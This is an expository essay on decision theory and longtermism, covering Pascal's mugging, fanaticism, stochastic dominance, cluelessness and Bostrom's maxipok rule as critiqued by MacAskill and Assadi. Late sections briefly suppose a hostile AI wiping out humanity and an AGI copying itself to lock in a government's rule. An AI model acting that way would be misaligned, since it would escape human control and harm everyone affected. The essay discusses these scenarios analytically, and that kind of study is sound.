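*Pascal's Mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun and tries to persuade the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. The name comes from a 2007 blog post of the same title by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

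1. The mugger promises to repay the money many times over. Pascal gives him a one in a thousand chance of keeping his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet.
2. Pascal refuses, sensibly. His one in a thousand was for a modest promise, and he thinks it much less likely that the mugger could deliver 20,000 livres.
3. The mugger now claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶.
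4. Pascal values happy days of life without limit, and two days twice as much as one. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one day to him. A promise of 10¹⁶ days would therefore be a fair trade.
5. The mugger offers 10¹⁸ days. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mistake may be to name a probability before he knows the size of the promise. If his credence fell at least as fast as the promise grew, as it did with the money, no offer would be worth taking. But he would have to be that confident about every possible promise, and he has admitted that he is fallible. It also doesn't help much to suppose that handing over the wallet might just as easily do vast harm. As *Pascal's Mugging* points out, unless the tiny probabilities on each side cancel exactly, any remaining difference will decide the matter.

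Bostrom bases his estimates of the future on astronomy and physics, whereas Pascal's mugger is a stranger who profits if people believe him. A 1 per cent credence in 10⁵² lives is therefore much easier to defend than Pascal's credence in magic. Fraud is no longer a concern, but acting on a minute chance is still uncomfortable. In a later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer. Instead of claiming magic powers, he relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

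Pascal's reasoning is fanatical. Fanaticism is the view that for any certain good and any probability above zero, however small, some finite good is so large that having that probability of it is better than having the certain good. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) includes the corresponding claim about disasters in its definition. Anyone who maximizes expected value and thinks that value has no upper limit must accept fanaticism and agree that Pascal should hand over his wallet.

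### The devil's tickets

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by 0.1%.

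Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

From this, Beckstead and Thomas derive a general result. Every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. It recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
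- It is timid. At some point, it permits refusing an arbitrarily large increase in the prize in order to avoid a tiny decrease in its probability.
- It denies transitivity, the principle that an option better than a second one must also beat anything the second one beats.

The proof starts with a theory that isn't timid. On such a theory, for any ticket, some larger prize makes up for a slightly lower probability of winning. Repeating this step brings the probability as close to zero as one likes, and by transitivity the last ticket is better than the first. A person who denies transitivity can approve of each trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last, but then every ticket is worse than some other, so none is the best to hold. Beckstead and Thomas leave that option to other writers and examine the costs of timidity and recklessness.

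### Ignoring small chances or capping value

The simplest timid policy is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold, such as one in 100,000. Pascal and the lone donor could then disregard the tiny chances they face, while a government considering a full percentage point of risk reduction would proceed as before.

A problem with ignoring tiny probabilities is that the result depends on how finely outcomes are divided. Extinction this century may have a probability of 20 per cent, but extinction by a particular virus on a particular day has a tiny one, so someone who divided the possibilities finely enough could ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. Their version still has the strange consequence that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below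 the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

A threshold below which chances are ignored also works badly for groups. If ten billion donors each ignored a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing catastrophe, together they would forgo a one-percentage-point reduction in risk. Petra Kosonen argues that longtermism can still hold if small probabilities are discounted, according to a forum summary of her paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*.

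Capping value is another timid policy. If no future could be worth more than a limit like 10¹² good lives, the donor's cut of 10⁻¹² would be worth at most one life and Bostrom's cut of 10⁻²⁰ practically nothing. The government's percentage point would still be worth up to ten billion lives, so a cap would keep much of the case for public action. It would also stop the mugger from overcoming any doubt just by promising more, but this cap is too high for Pascal to keep his wallet. A trillion lives of a century each contain more than 3 × 10¹⁶ days, so at his credence of 10⁻¹⁶ a promise of that many happy days would be worth over three. To keep the wallet, he would need a cap below 10¹⁶ days or a lower credence.

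The drawback of capping value is that value is then no longer additive, contrary to one of Bostrom's four assumptions. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with two bets on a coin toss. In the first, heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the cap, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years, so the first bet is better.

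A cap on the total value of the world also makes the importance of helping people depend on events that nobody can affect. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world would be near its limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would have only trivial value. Small chances can also regain their influence under a cap. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot completely rule out that the past was secretly horrible. Its citizens might do better to help a few people in the unlikely case that the past was horrible than to help everyone in the likely case that it was not.

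Tarsney and Thomas tentatively extend their point about the average view to theories that give extra lives less and less value as the population grows. If the background population is large enough, such theories may behave much like additive ones. Whether astronomical numbers of future lives could then carry great weight again depends on how those numbers compare with the background population.

### Stochastic dominance

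Tarsney proposes in *Exceeding Expectations* to replace expected value with a weaker rule, which forbids choosing an option only if another option stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of value, and a higher probability of reaching some level.

For example, option A saves ten people if a fair coin lands heads and five if it lands tails. Option B saves five on heads and eight on tails. Both are certain to save at least five and have an even chance of saving at least eight, but only A can save ten. A therefore dominates B, even though B would do better if the coin landed tails.

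On its own, this rule forbids very little. Suppose a doctor can either save one life for certain or take an even chance of saving three. The gamble has the higher expected value, but neither option dominates, because the certain option is more likely to save at least one person and the gamble is more likely to save three. The rule therefore allows the doctor to choose either.

Tarsney's central result is that uncertainty about the rest of the world can change this. Suppose that the doctor cares about the total value in the world and is unsure what it will be apart from her own choice. Measure it in lives above or below her best guess, and let the probability density fall by about a tenth with each further life in either direction. Her chances of reaching three different totals are then:

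| Total to reach | Save one for certain | Even chance of saving three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 lives below her best guess | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Her best guess | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| 20 lives above her best guess | 7.5% | 8.0% |

The gamble is also better at every other level, so it now dominates, and she must take it. Saving one life for certain no longer has special appeal, because the total was never certain.

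Long shots need much more background uncertainty to dominate. With a distribution of the same shape, a one in a trillion chance could dominate saving one life only if the doctor's uncertainty were spread over trillions of lives. A chance of 10⁻²⁰ would need a spread of about 10²⁰ lives. The rule can therefore require taking ordinary good bets while allowing Pascal to refuse the mugger, without setting an arbitrary cutoff.

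But it doesn't clearly excuse the lone donor. Tarsney and Thomas note that Earth alone has held trillions of vertebrates at any time in its recent history, so someone who counts all of them, and any beings elsewhere, could easily be uncertain by more than a trillion lives. Somebody with little background uncertainty could refuse a 99 per cent chance of saving a million people to save one for certain. What a person ought to do would then depend on how little she knows about distant matters. Tarsney admits that this is implausible at first and tries to defend it.

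### Accepting fanaticism

Hayden Wilkinson uses this dependence on ignorance to defend fanaticism. In what Russell calls the Indology argument, someone who rejects fanaticism is unsure how much value there was in ancient India. She can end up with a preference between a safe and a risky option that she knows she would reverse if she studied the subject, whatever she found out. It seems absurd that she should have to avoid studying ancient India to keep her preference, or study it to choose between two options that have nothing to do with it.

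Fanatics face a similar problem. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every prize is finite. Suppose a fanatic holds one such gamble and could swap it for another just like it. Whatever her gamble paid, she would then want to swap her winnings for the other gamble, even though the two gambles were equally good beforehand. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory, not just expected value, violates one of two very plausible principles about comparing gambles with their outcomes.

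A more serious problem for Bostrom is that recklessness almost inevitably leads to an obsession with infinity. If a tiny chance of some finite prize is better than a certain good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be at least as attractive. A consistent fanatic would therefore prefer any chance of infinite value to the certainty of 10⁵² lives. Reducing existential risk might still be the best way to pursue infinite value, but the reason would no longer be the number of people who could live across the reachable universe. So the two problems that Bostrom's note sets aside are closely connected.

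Beckstead and Thomas also argue that someone who is unsure whether fanaticism is true, and who handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected value, must act as if it is true. That may be a reason to reject that approach to moral uncertainty. None of the options is comfortable. A reader can reasonably hold that a percentage point of existential risk matters enormously while remaining undecided about whether a chance of 10⁻²⁰ should guide action.

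### Effects that nobody can foresee

All of these theories take the probabilities as given. A separate objection is that nobody knows enough about the distant future to estimate them. Bostrom invites this objection when he says that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its effect on existential risk, which could be good or bad, than for the lives saved.

The philosopher G. E. Moore had a similar worry in 1903. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Moore wrote that no rational person would guide a choice by forecasts reaching beyond a few centuries. Recent philosophers call the problem cluelessness. In a 2016 paper, Greaves distinguished a harmless kind from a troubling one. In the harmless kind, the unknown effects cancel in expectation. For example, asking a stranger for the time may change which children he has, and so alter all later history, but there is no more reason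 to expect harm from this than benefit.

Saving a billion people is different because there are real reasons on both sides, and no one knows how to weigh them. The people saved would include scientists who might make the world safer and others who might speed up dangerous inventions. There would also be more wealth, but more competition for resources.

Suppose that saving the billion would either raise or lower existential risk by 10⁻⁵. On the Earth-only estimate, that is a loss or gain of 10¹¹ lives. If the odds are exactly even, the two effects cancel and the billion lives decide the matter. If the odds are 51 to 49 that the risk goes up, the expected loss is two billion lives, and the rescue looks like a mistake. Hardly anyone could defend 50 per cent over 51. If the probability can only be narrowed to between 45 and 55 per cent, the expected effect lies anywhere between a loss and a gain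 of ten billion lives, and the calculation doesn't settle whether to save the billion.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that if the long-run effects of ordinary aid are so unclear, there is reason to prefer work aimed directly at those effects, where there is at least some evidence about whether it will help or harm. A stockpile of vaccines, for example, is more likely to lower the risk of a deadly pandemic than to raise it. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't cover every precaution. Bostrom himself warns that people could exploit alarm about speculative risks to justify aggression or oppressive security agencies, and that clumsy attempts at prevention could easily increase existential risk overall.

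### How long influence lasts

Even a precaution that works may not matter for long, because later events can undo its effects. Tarsney builds a model to test this version of the epistemic challenge to longtermism. He accepts the total view, precise probabilities and expected value reasoning, and asks whether the case for longtermism holds under those assumptions.

In the model, Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on existential risk would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by p. To get a cautious figure for p, he assumes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise that chance by one percentage point. The money buys 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours of work available in that time, so p is the same fraction of one percentage point, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

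After the first thousand years, the benefit lasts until an event makes the earlier success irrelevant, such as a later catastrophe or the rise of another civilization that would have taken humanity's place if humanity had died out. If these events occur at a yearly rate r and humanity stays on Earth, the research is worth approximately p × v ÷ r, as in Thorstad's constant-risk model, except that v is now the value of a year instead of a century. Tarsney sets v at six billion years of healthy life, so the research beats public health only if r is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, or roughly one such event in 80 million years. That condition is very hard to meet, because the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might exceed the limit by itself.

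Settling other stars makes the condition much easier to meet, because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. The threshold rises to about 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ a year, the 1.3 per cent per century that Thorstad disputes. Below that threshold, cutting r from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 makes the research ten thousand times more valuable, because the civilization lasts ten times as long and its territory grows a thousandfold.

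Nobody knows what r is, and this uncertainty favours the research. Suppose there is only a one in a thousand chance that humanity will settle the stars with r as low as one in a million. That possibility alone would make the research about 47,000 times as valuable as the health programmes. But the probability that this future arrives and that the $1 million saved it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, even lower than Pascal's credence in the mugger. Tarsney therefore concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust to someone willing to act on such small chances, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on them.

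A defender can answer that Tarsney deliberately made p unrealistically small, since early spending on a neglected problem should achieve more than the average hour of a thousand-year effort. Todd's estimate implies that $1 million lowers extinction risk by 10⁻⁷, which is comparable to the voter's chance. If the reduction applies only to this century, and each of the next nine carries a 20 per cent risk, the chance of surviving the thousand years rises by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. The research would then have a higher expected value than public health spending, even without space settlement, as long as r stayed below 0.8 per cent a year. Tarsney is reasonably confident that r is below 1 per cent. A donor therefore has little need of fanaticism if they trust Todd's figure, but depends on it almost completely if they trust Tarsney's lower bound, which is five million times smaller.

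## Using maxipok to choose between actions

Maxipok is the rule of choosing the action most likely to lead to an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. It simplifies real decisions, where nobody can list every possible future with its value and probability, because the only thing to compare is each action's chance of an OK outcome. Someone following it does not need to know how good a good future would be, or how much worse one catastrophe would be than another.

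Bostrom intends maxipok for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and he calls it "at best" a rule of thumb for setting priorities. He wants such a rule because this unrestricted altruism is scarce, and he does not want people to waste it on projects that feel good but achieve little. Near the end of the paper, however, he makes the stronger claim that, on certain assumptions, making the right decision "simplifies to" following maxipok. Most of the later dispute is about what those assumptions are and whether they hold.

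### Safety before speed

Bostrom introduced maxipok in his 2002 paper, calling it "a kind of satisficing rule". To satisfice is to settle for something good enough instead of looking for the best. Maxipok is satisficing in that it treats all OK outcomes alike, but it also involves maximizing the chance of getting one.

A year later, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom reached nearly the same rule by considering how many lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could power 10²⁵ emulated minds, as in his 2013 estimate, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Even with only ten billion biological people around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second. These losses at first seem to imply that a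 utilitarian should try to speed up technology above all else.

Bostrom replies that never settling the stars would be far worse than settling them late. Suppose that the supercluster could support people at a steady rate for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would then lose a hundredth of the total value, which is as much as one percentage point of extra safety would gain. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom considers one percentage point worth a delay of "over 10 million years". He concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's priority "number one, two, three and four".

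Bostrom adds that even the slightest effect on the chance of settlement outweighs any effect on its date, which is a slight overstatement. On the figures above, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total value, so it matters more than a change in risk of less than a billionth. But few actions that could delay space settlement by a year would change the risk by so little.

Under maxipok, whether to speed up or slow down depends on how the change affects existential risk. If humanity faces a 20 per cent existential risk per century until it reaches a safer state, each extra year of waiting adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk. The expected loss from that added risk is some two million times the loss from a year's wasted starlight, which is a reason to hurry. In 2002 Bostrom recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up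 those that protect against them. Vaccines and disease sensors, for instance, should arrive before the means to engineer new plagues.

The preference for safety over speed also depends on counting future people. On a person-affecting view, delay is bad because people now alive will die during it, and faster medical progress might have let some of them live to enjoy a settled universe. Bostrom accepts that a utilitarian who holds this view would have to balance speed against safety.

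### Maximin and expected value

Because maxipok is concerned with disasters, one could easily confuse it with maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom points out that they have very different implications. Nobody can eliminate existential risk completely, since physical changes that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could in principle destroy the Earth at any moment. Imminent extinction is therefore the worst case whatever anyone does, and maximin recommends whatever would be best if extinction were about to happen. Everyone should start partying. (The political philosopher John Rawls used the same name for a principle about improving the prospects of the worst-off classes in society, which this objection does not necessarily affect.)

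Suppose a careful policy carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and a carefree one carries 20 per cent. If extinction occurs, the remaining time is worth 1 under the careful policy and 2 under the carefree one. Otherwise, the future is worth 1,000 under either policy. Maximin favours the carefree policy because its worst outcome is worth 2 rather than 1. Maxipok favours the careful policy because it has a 90 per cent chance of an OK outcome, compared with 80 per cent. The careful policy also has the higher expected value, at 900.1 against 800.4.

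That agreement depends on the two surviving futures being equally good. If the careful policy led to a future worth only 800, its expected value would fall to 720.1 and the carefree policy would be better. Maxipok would still recommend the careful policy, because both futures are OK and the rule ignores the difference between them.

### Splitting the gain in two

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, give a formula that isolates what maxipok leaves out. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which the person simply wastes the time or money available:

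gain from x = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

- Px is the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe if the person does x, and Pb is the same probability under the baseline.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if the person does x and no existential catastrophe happens, and Kb is the corresponding value under the baseline.

The formula sets the value of existential catastrophe to zero, so the expected value of x is PxKx and the expected value of the baseline is PbKb. Adding and subtracting PxKb splits the difference between them into the two terms. MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. A trajectory change here means a lasting change in the value of the long-term future that does not come from preventing an existential catastrophe.

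If every available action has the same K, the second term is zero, and ranking actions by their chance of an OK outcome gives the same order as ranking them by expected value. Maxipok can also pick the right action when K differs slightly between actions, as long as the differences in risk are large enough to outweigh the differences in K.

The formula also lets us compare reducing the risk of catastrophe with improving the future that follows. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Raising that to 81 per cent is worth as much as making the surviving future 1.25 per cent better, because 0.8 × 1.25 per cent is one percentage point. Kb multiplies both sides, so the result is the same whether the future would hold 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵². The enormous size of the future is therefore a reason to care about both kinds of change, but not a reason to prefer reducing existential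 risk to improving the future in other ways.

In MacAskill and Assadi's Strong World Government case, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A world government would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If Kb is 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The net effect is −0.04, so the government does more harm than good, but someone following maxipok would still choose it.

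The case depends on the 5 per cent loss being certain. Suppose instead that the government had a 5 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that left the future worthless, and otherwise did no harm.

| Option | Chance of an OK outcome | Value if the outcome is OK | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government with a certain 5% loss | 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
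| World government with a 5% chance of worthless tyranny | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |

Both versions of the government have the same expected value. Maxipok correctly rejects the second, which risks a total loss, but approves the first because the rule doesn't count a small, certain loss. In practice, a permanent authoritarian government would probably bring both a certain loss and a risk of total loss, and maxipok would advise against it if the chance of lasting tyranny were more than 1 per cent.

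The result also assumes that the danger the government removes exists only in this century. If the same 1 per cent risk returned every century and the government prevented it each time, it would prevent a cumulative risk of 5.9 per cent over six centuries. That would outweigh the government's 5 per cent downside, assuming that most of the future's value lies beyond those six centuries.

### Beckstead's adjustment and Bostrom's reply

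In 2013, the year Bostrom's paper appeared, Nick Beckstead objected that Bostrom's argument overlooks trajectory changes, and he proposed an adjustment to the *Astronomical Waste* argument. He agreed that the size of the future makes humanity's long-term potential extremely important, but denied that this alone makes preventing catastrophes the best way to improve it. For example, extinction would be a far bigger problem than a slightly worse set of social norms, but the norms might be easier to change, or fewer people might be working on them.

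Beckstead distinguished changes that alter the course of history from those that only make something happen sooner. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so a little later. The group that wrote the United States Constitution, however, could easily have written a different document, and the Constitution has since become hard to amend. Beckstead thought that better education, science and political institutions could alter the course of history for the better in many small ways, even if nobody could predict which changes would last. He claimed only that the argument from astronomical numbers does not settle whether such work is better than reducing specific existential risks.

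Bostrom answered that a principle can always be made more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it becomes "do what is best", which is safe but useless. Many harmful trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, since the concept covers permanent and radically inferior states. In a passage that MacAskill and Assadi quote, he wrote that the concept's usefulness depends on how far likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If they vary continuously, people need a more complicated calculation. But he added that extinction is a sharp divide, and raised the thought that many sufficiently good civilizations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning they would get ever closer to the best possible course.

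He also conceded that global values and coordination might vary by degrees and affect the long-term outcome by degrees. Bostrom hints at the same idea in the 2013 paper, where he says that a temporary dip in welfare might be worth accepting for "a slightly more efficient" use of humanity's potential. Because settlers can't travel faster than light, he expects a civilization to need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually use. A small inefficiency that lasted all that time would add up to a vast loss. He uses this reasoning to explain why a badly flawed future is a catastrophe, but it applies equally to a slight flaw, which maxipok ignores.

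### Are likely futures either very good or nearly worthless?

MacAskill and Assadi turn Bostrom's condition into a thesis they call Dichotomy. According to Dichotomy, nearly all possible futures fall into two clusters, one with little or no value and one with very high value, and nothing people do can lead to a future outside them. If people can move probability from the low cluster to the high one, and if differences within a cluster are comparatively tiny, trajectory impact hardly matters. They then restate maxipok as the claim that, in the most important decisions, any action close to the best overall must also be about as close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieved 90 per cent of the greatest possible gain might have to achieve 88 per cent of the greatest possible reduction in risk.

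They consider three arguments for Dichotomy. One is Bostrom's suggestion that good civilizations converge. Perhaps any society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value will go on to achieve 90 per cent, just as a planet's gravity captures any object that comes close enough. One reason to expect this is that people soon gain little from spending more on themselves. Suppose that someone's satisfaction is 100 × ln(x) + y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. She will spend 100 on herself and the rest on doing good, because after the first 100, each extra unit adds more to her satisfaction if she spends it on doing good. With an income of 1,000 she gives away 90 per cent, and with a million, 99.99 per cent. In an immensely rich future, even a weak wish to do good could direct almost all resources.

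The argument explains why rich people might give nearly everything to causes, but not why they would choose the right ones. MacAskill and Assadi imagine them building endless temples to a favourite god. Some selfish desires also have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible. The wish to be the richest person alive is limited for any one person, who can stop once ahead, but not when many people compete. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind. Convergence is still possible, but the case for it depends on people finding the right values as well as having the money to act on them.

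Another argument is that value may have an upper limit low enough that most surviving civilizations would come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with peace, scientific progress and a restored natural world. By ordinary standards, this is most of what anyone could hope for, and few people would accept a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction for a chance of something better.

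Capping value has costs that also arise in discussions of fanaticism, but it raises a new difficulty here because misery seems to have no such limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain, and a technology that would either end civilization painlessly or make this hell ten times larger. If the larger hell is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of that outcome is below one in ten. (The paper gives this figure as the chance of extinction, apparently by mistake.) There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If happiness reaches its limit in roughly one of them while misery keeps adding up across all of them, a chance of more than one in 10²² of the worst future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. This view would hardly support maxipok, since it might imply that extinction is preferable.

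The remaining argument is that the best use of resources may be far better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever good produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If ordinary uses achieve less than a thousandth as much, a future without valorium is close to worthless by comparison, even if it is pleasant. Because people choose what to build, it would not be enough to show that most *possible* arrangements of matter are worthless. General Motors makes cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

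The evidence from human experience is mixed. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life, or perhaps all of it, for a few seconds of the bliss that accompanied his epilepsy. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too. MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by years that are neither good nor bad. Three days is roughly a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten years implicitly denies that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic,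 and human imagination may be a poor guide because people did not evolve to experience bliss.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium is vastly better than everything else, the future can end up anywhere between the two clusters, because different groups may control different parts of space and only some of them may produce it. Suppose the best use of a star is worth 1,000 and every other use is worth 1. If the groups that produce valorium hold 30 per cent of the stars, the average star is worth 300.7. If they hold 31 per cent, it is worth about 310.7. With an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, that extra percentage point of territory is worth 0.8 × 10, or about 8, while a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk is worth 0.01 × 300.7, or about 3. The better project depends on how hard each change is to make.

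In the online discussion of the paper, one reader replied that division could support Dichotomy instead. If thousands of independent groups shared the stars, their successes and failures would average out, and the total would be hard to influence. This is a good argument about accidents that affect one group at a time, but it is weaker for anything that influences all the groups from the start, such as the rules for dividing up space or the moral ideas common when the settlers left.

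MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two theories. On the first, which supports Dichotomy, every future is worth either 0 or 100. On the second, futures range evenly between those values. An action that would improve the future by 10 points on the second theory is still worth 5 in expectation, so doubt reduces the value of trajectory changes without removing it. But that value hardly matters if the stakes are much higher on the first theory. If the best futures are worth 100,000 on that theory, raising their probability by one percentage point is worth 500 in expectation, compared with 5 for the trajectory change.

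They reply that nobody knows how to compare the stakes of rival moral theories, and that always following the theory with the highest stakes leads to absurd results. Someone who takes seriously a theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than ordinary uses should also consider one on which it is a hundred thousand times better, then one on which it is ten billion times better. Unless her credence falls as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme theories will always decide what she should do, as in the St Petersburg gamble. This is a good objection to defending Dichotomy by appeal to high stakes alone, but it leaves a real possibility that the thesis is roughly true.

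### How long smaller changes last

Another defence of maxipok is that only catastrophes have permanent effects. If a reform makes the world 5 per cent better for a thousand years of a billion-year future, it raises the future's total value by a fraction of only 0.05 × 10³ ÷ 10⁹, or 5 × 10⁻⁸. At the exchange rate above, a cut in existential risk of 4 × 10⁻⁸ would be worth as much. Even India's caste divisions, which go back thousands of years, have lasted for only a few millionths of a billion years.

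MacAskill and Assadi answer that the coming century could bring lock-in, in which civilization enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They judge this to be at least as likely as extinction, though they don't calculate the odds. One mechanism is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A government could have such a system enforce a constitution, and the system could keep exact copies of itself in many places and check that its goals had not changed. The other mechanism is the division of space. Because stars are so far apart, a group that holds a star system may be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker, so the first settlers could keep their territory indefinitely.

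Brief advantages could then have permanent effects. A dictator who would otherwise have ruled for ten years might use such an advantage to rule for another twenty, and in that time acquire the AI that makes his rule permanent. Permanence is far from certain, because an AI system might still drift from its original purpose as it learned more about the world and its concepts changed. But if a 5 per cent improvement has a 1 per cent chance of lasting for the full billion years, its expected value is 5 × 10⁻⁴ of the total, ten thousand times that of the reform that fades after a thousand years.

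If only extinction had lasting effects, that would justify maximizing the chance that *some* civilization descended from humanity survives, whatever its character, rather than following maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi point out that a hostile AI that wiped out human beings might continue such a civilization, so someone who accepted the claim would have no long-term reason to prevent the takeover. Maxipok gives a reason to prevent it only because a lasting bad state counts as a catastrophe, which assumes that bad states can last.

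### Judging a rule of thumb

Maxipok could still be a good rule of thumb. Another reader in the same online discussion objected that a heuristic cannot be true or false. The sensible test is how often it gives good advice compared with other rules, and a rule can do well on that test despite failing in the world-government case. MacAskill and Assadi refute the much stronger claim that maxipok holds in practically all of the most important decisions, which the reader doubted Bostrom had ever believed. Bostrom's description of maxipok as "at best" a rule of thumb supports this reading, although his remark about decisions that simplify to maxipok is closer to the stronger claim.

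The same reader suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most of the lock-ins that predictably move humanity away from the best futures leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. Those lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so someone who followed maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. This idea fits well with Bostrom's example of a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for, in which he counts choosing unwisely as an existential risk. A follower of maxipok therefore has a reason to postpone permanent decisions until people understand them better, which is also one of MacAskill and Assadi's main recommendations.

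MacAskill and Assadi propose working instead on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Examples include the legal rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space and the design of a first world government. MacAskill and Assadi would also like major international agreements to lapse unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming resources beyond the Earth. Their threshold includes gains from both terms of the formula, so it is more accurate than maxipok. It is also harder to apply, because it requires knowing which values and institutions would make the future better, and rival governments might agree not to end the world long before they could agree on that.

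Maxipok is probably still a good guide for choosing between a vaccine programme and a new opera house, or between two ways of preventing a pandemic. Such actions may change the chance of survival, but there is little reason to expect them to make the future systematically better or worse if we survive. Maxipok is least reliable when an action increases safety by setting up something permanent, as the world government does. In those cases, even a rough estimate of the formula's second term is worth making.

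### Surveillance, repression and violence

A rule that ranks one goal above all others can also tempt people to use terrible means. Torres, whose 2015 paper examined the definition of existential risk, has since become a prominent critic of longtermism. According to the magazine Farsight, Torres warns that "true believers" could use longtermism's vision of an astronomically large future to justify "extreme measures, including violence". The worry follows easily from Bostrom's arithmetic. If reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, someone who expected a massacre to reduce the risk by that much could argue that the benefits far outweighed the deaths.

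In 2002, Bostrom defended the use of force in one extreme case. He imagined that laboratories would soon be able to build self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere, and that some countries refused all regulation. If persuasion failed, he argued, other states would have to threaten or use force, and the need to save humanity would override the normal prohibition on violating a country's sovereignty. He added that inaction must be highly likely to lead to existential catastrophe, that the force must be no greater than necessary, and that it might be right to compensate the people of the country attacked. These conditions rule out violence for the sake of a tiny reduction in risk, but they are Bostrom's additions and not part of maxipok.

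Bostrom is more wary in the 2013 paper. He still says that some future dangers might require every state to monitor and regulate each significant group or individual in its territory. But he warns that alarm about speculative risks could be used to excuse aggression, oppression and limits on the liberties that "keep societies free and sane". Few institutions can act wisely against a danger that has not yet appeared. In a note to his urn comparison, he adds that the power to monitor the whole world's population or censor dangerous information indefinitely would create "very significant existential risks" without adequate safeguards. A repressive regime might use that power to make itself permanent. He also suggests keeping the total amount of public fear roughly constant, so that people who worry more about existential risk worry less about smaller dangers such as the occasional terrorist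 attack.

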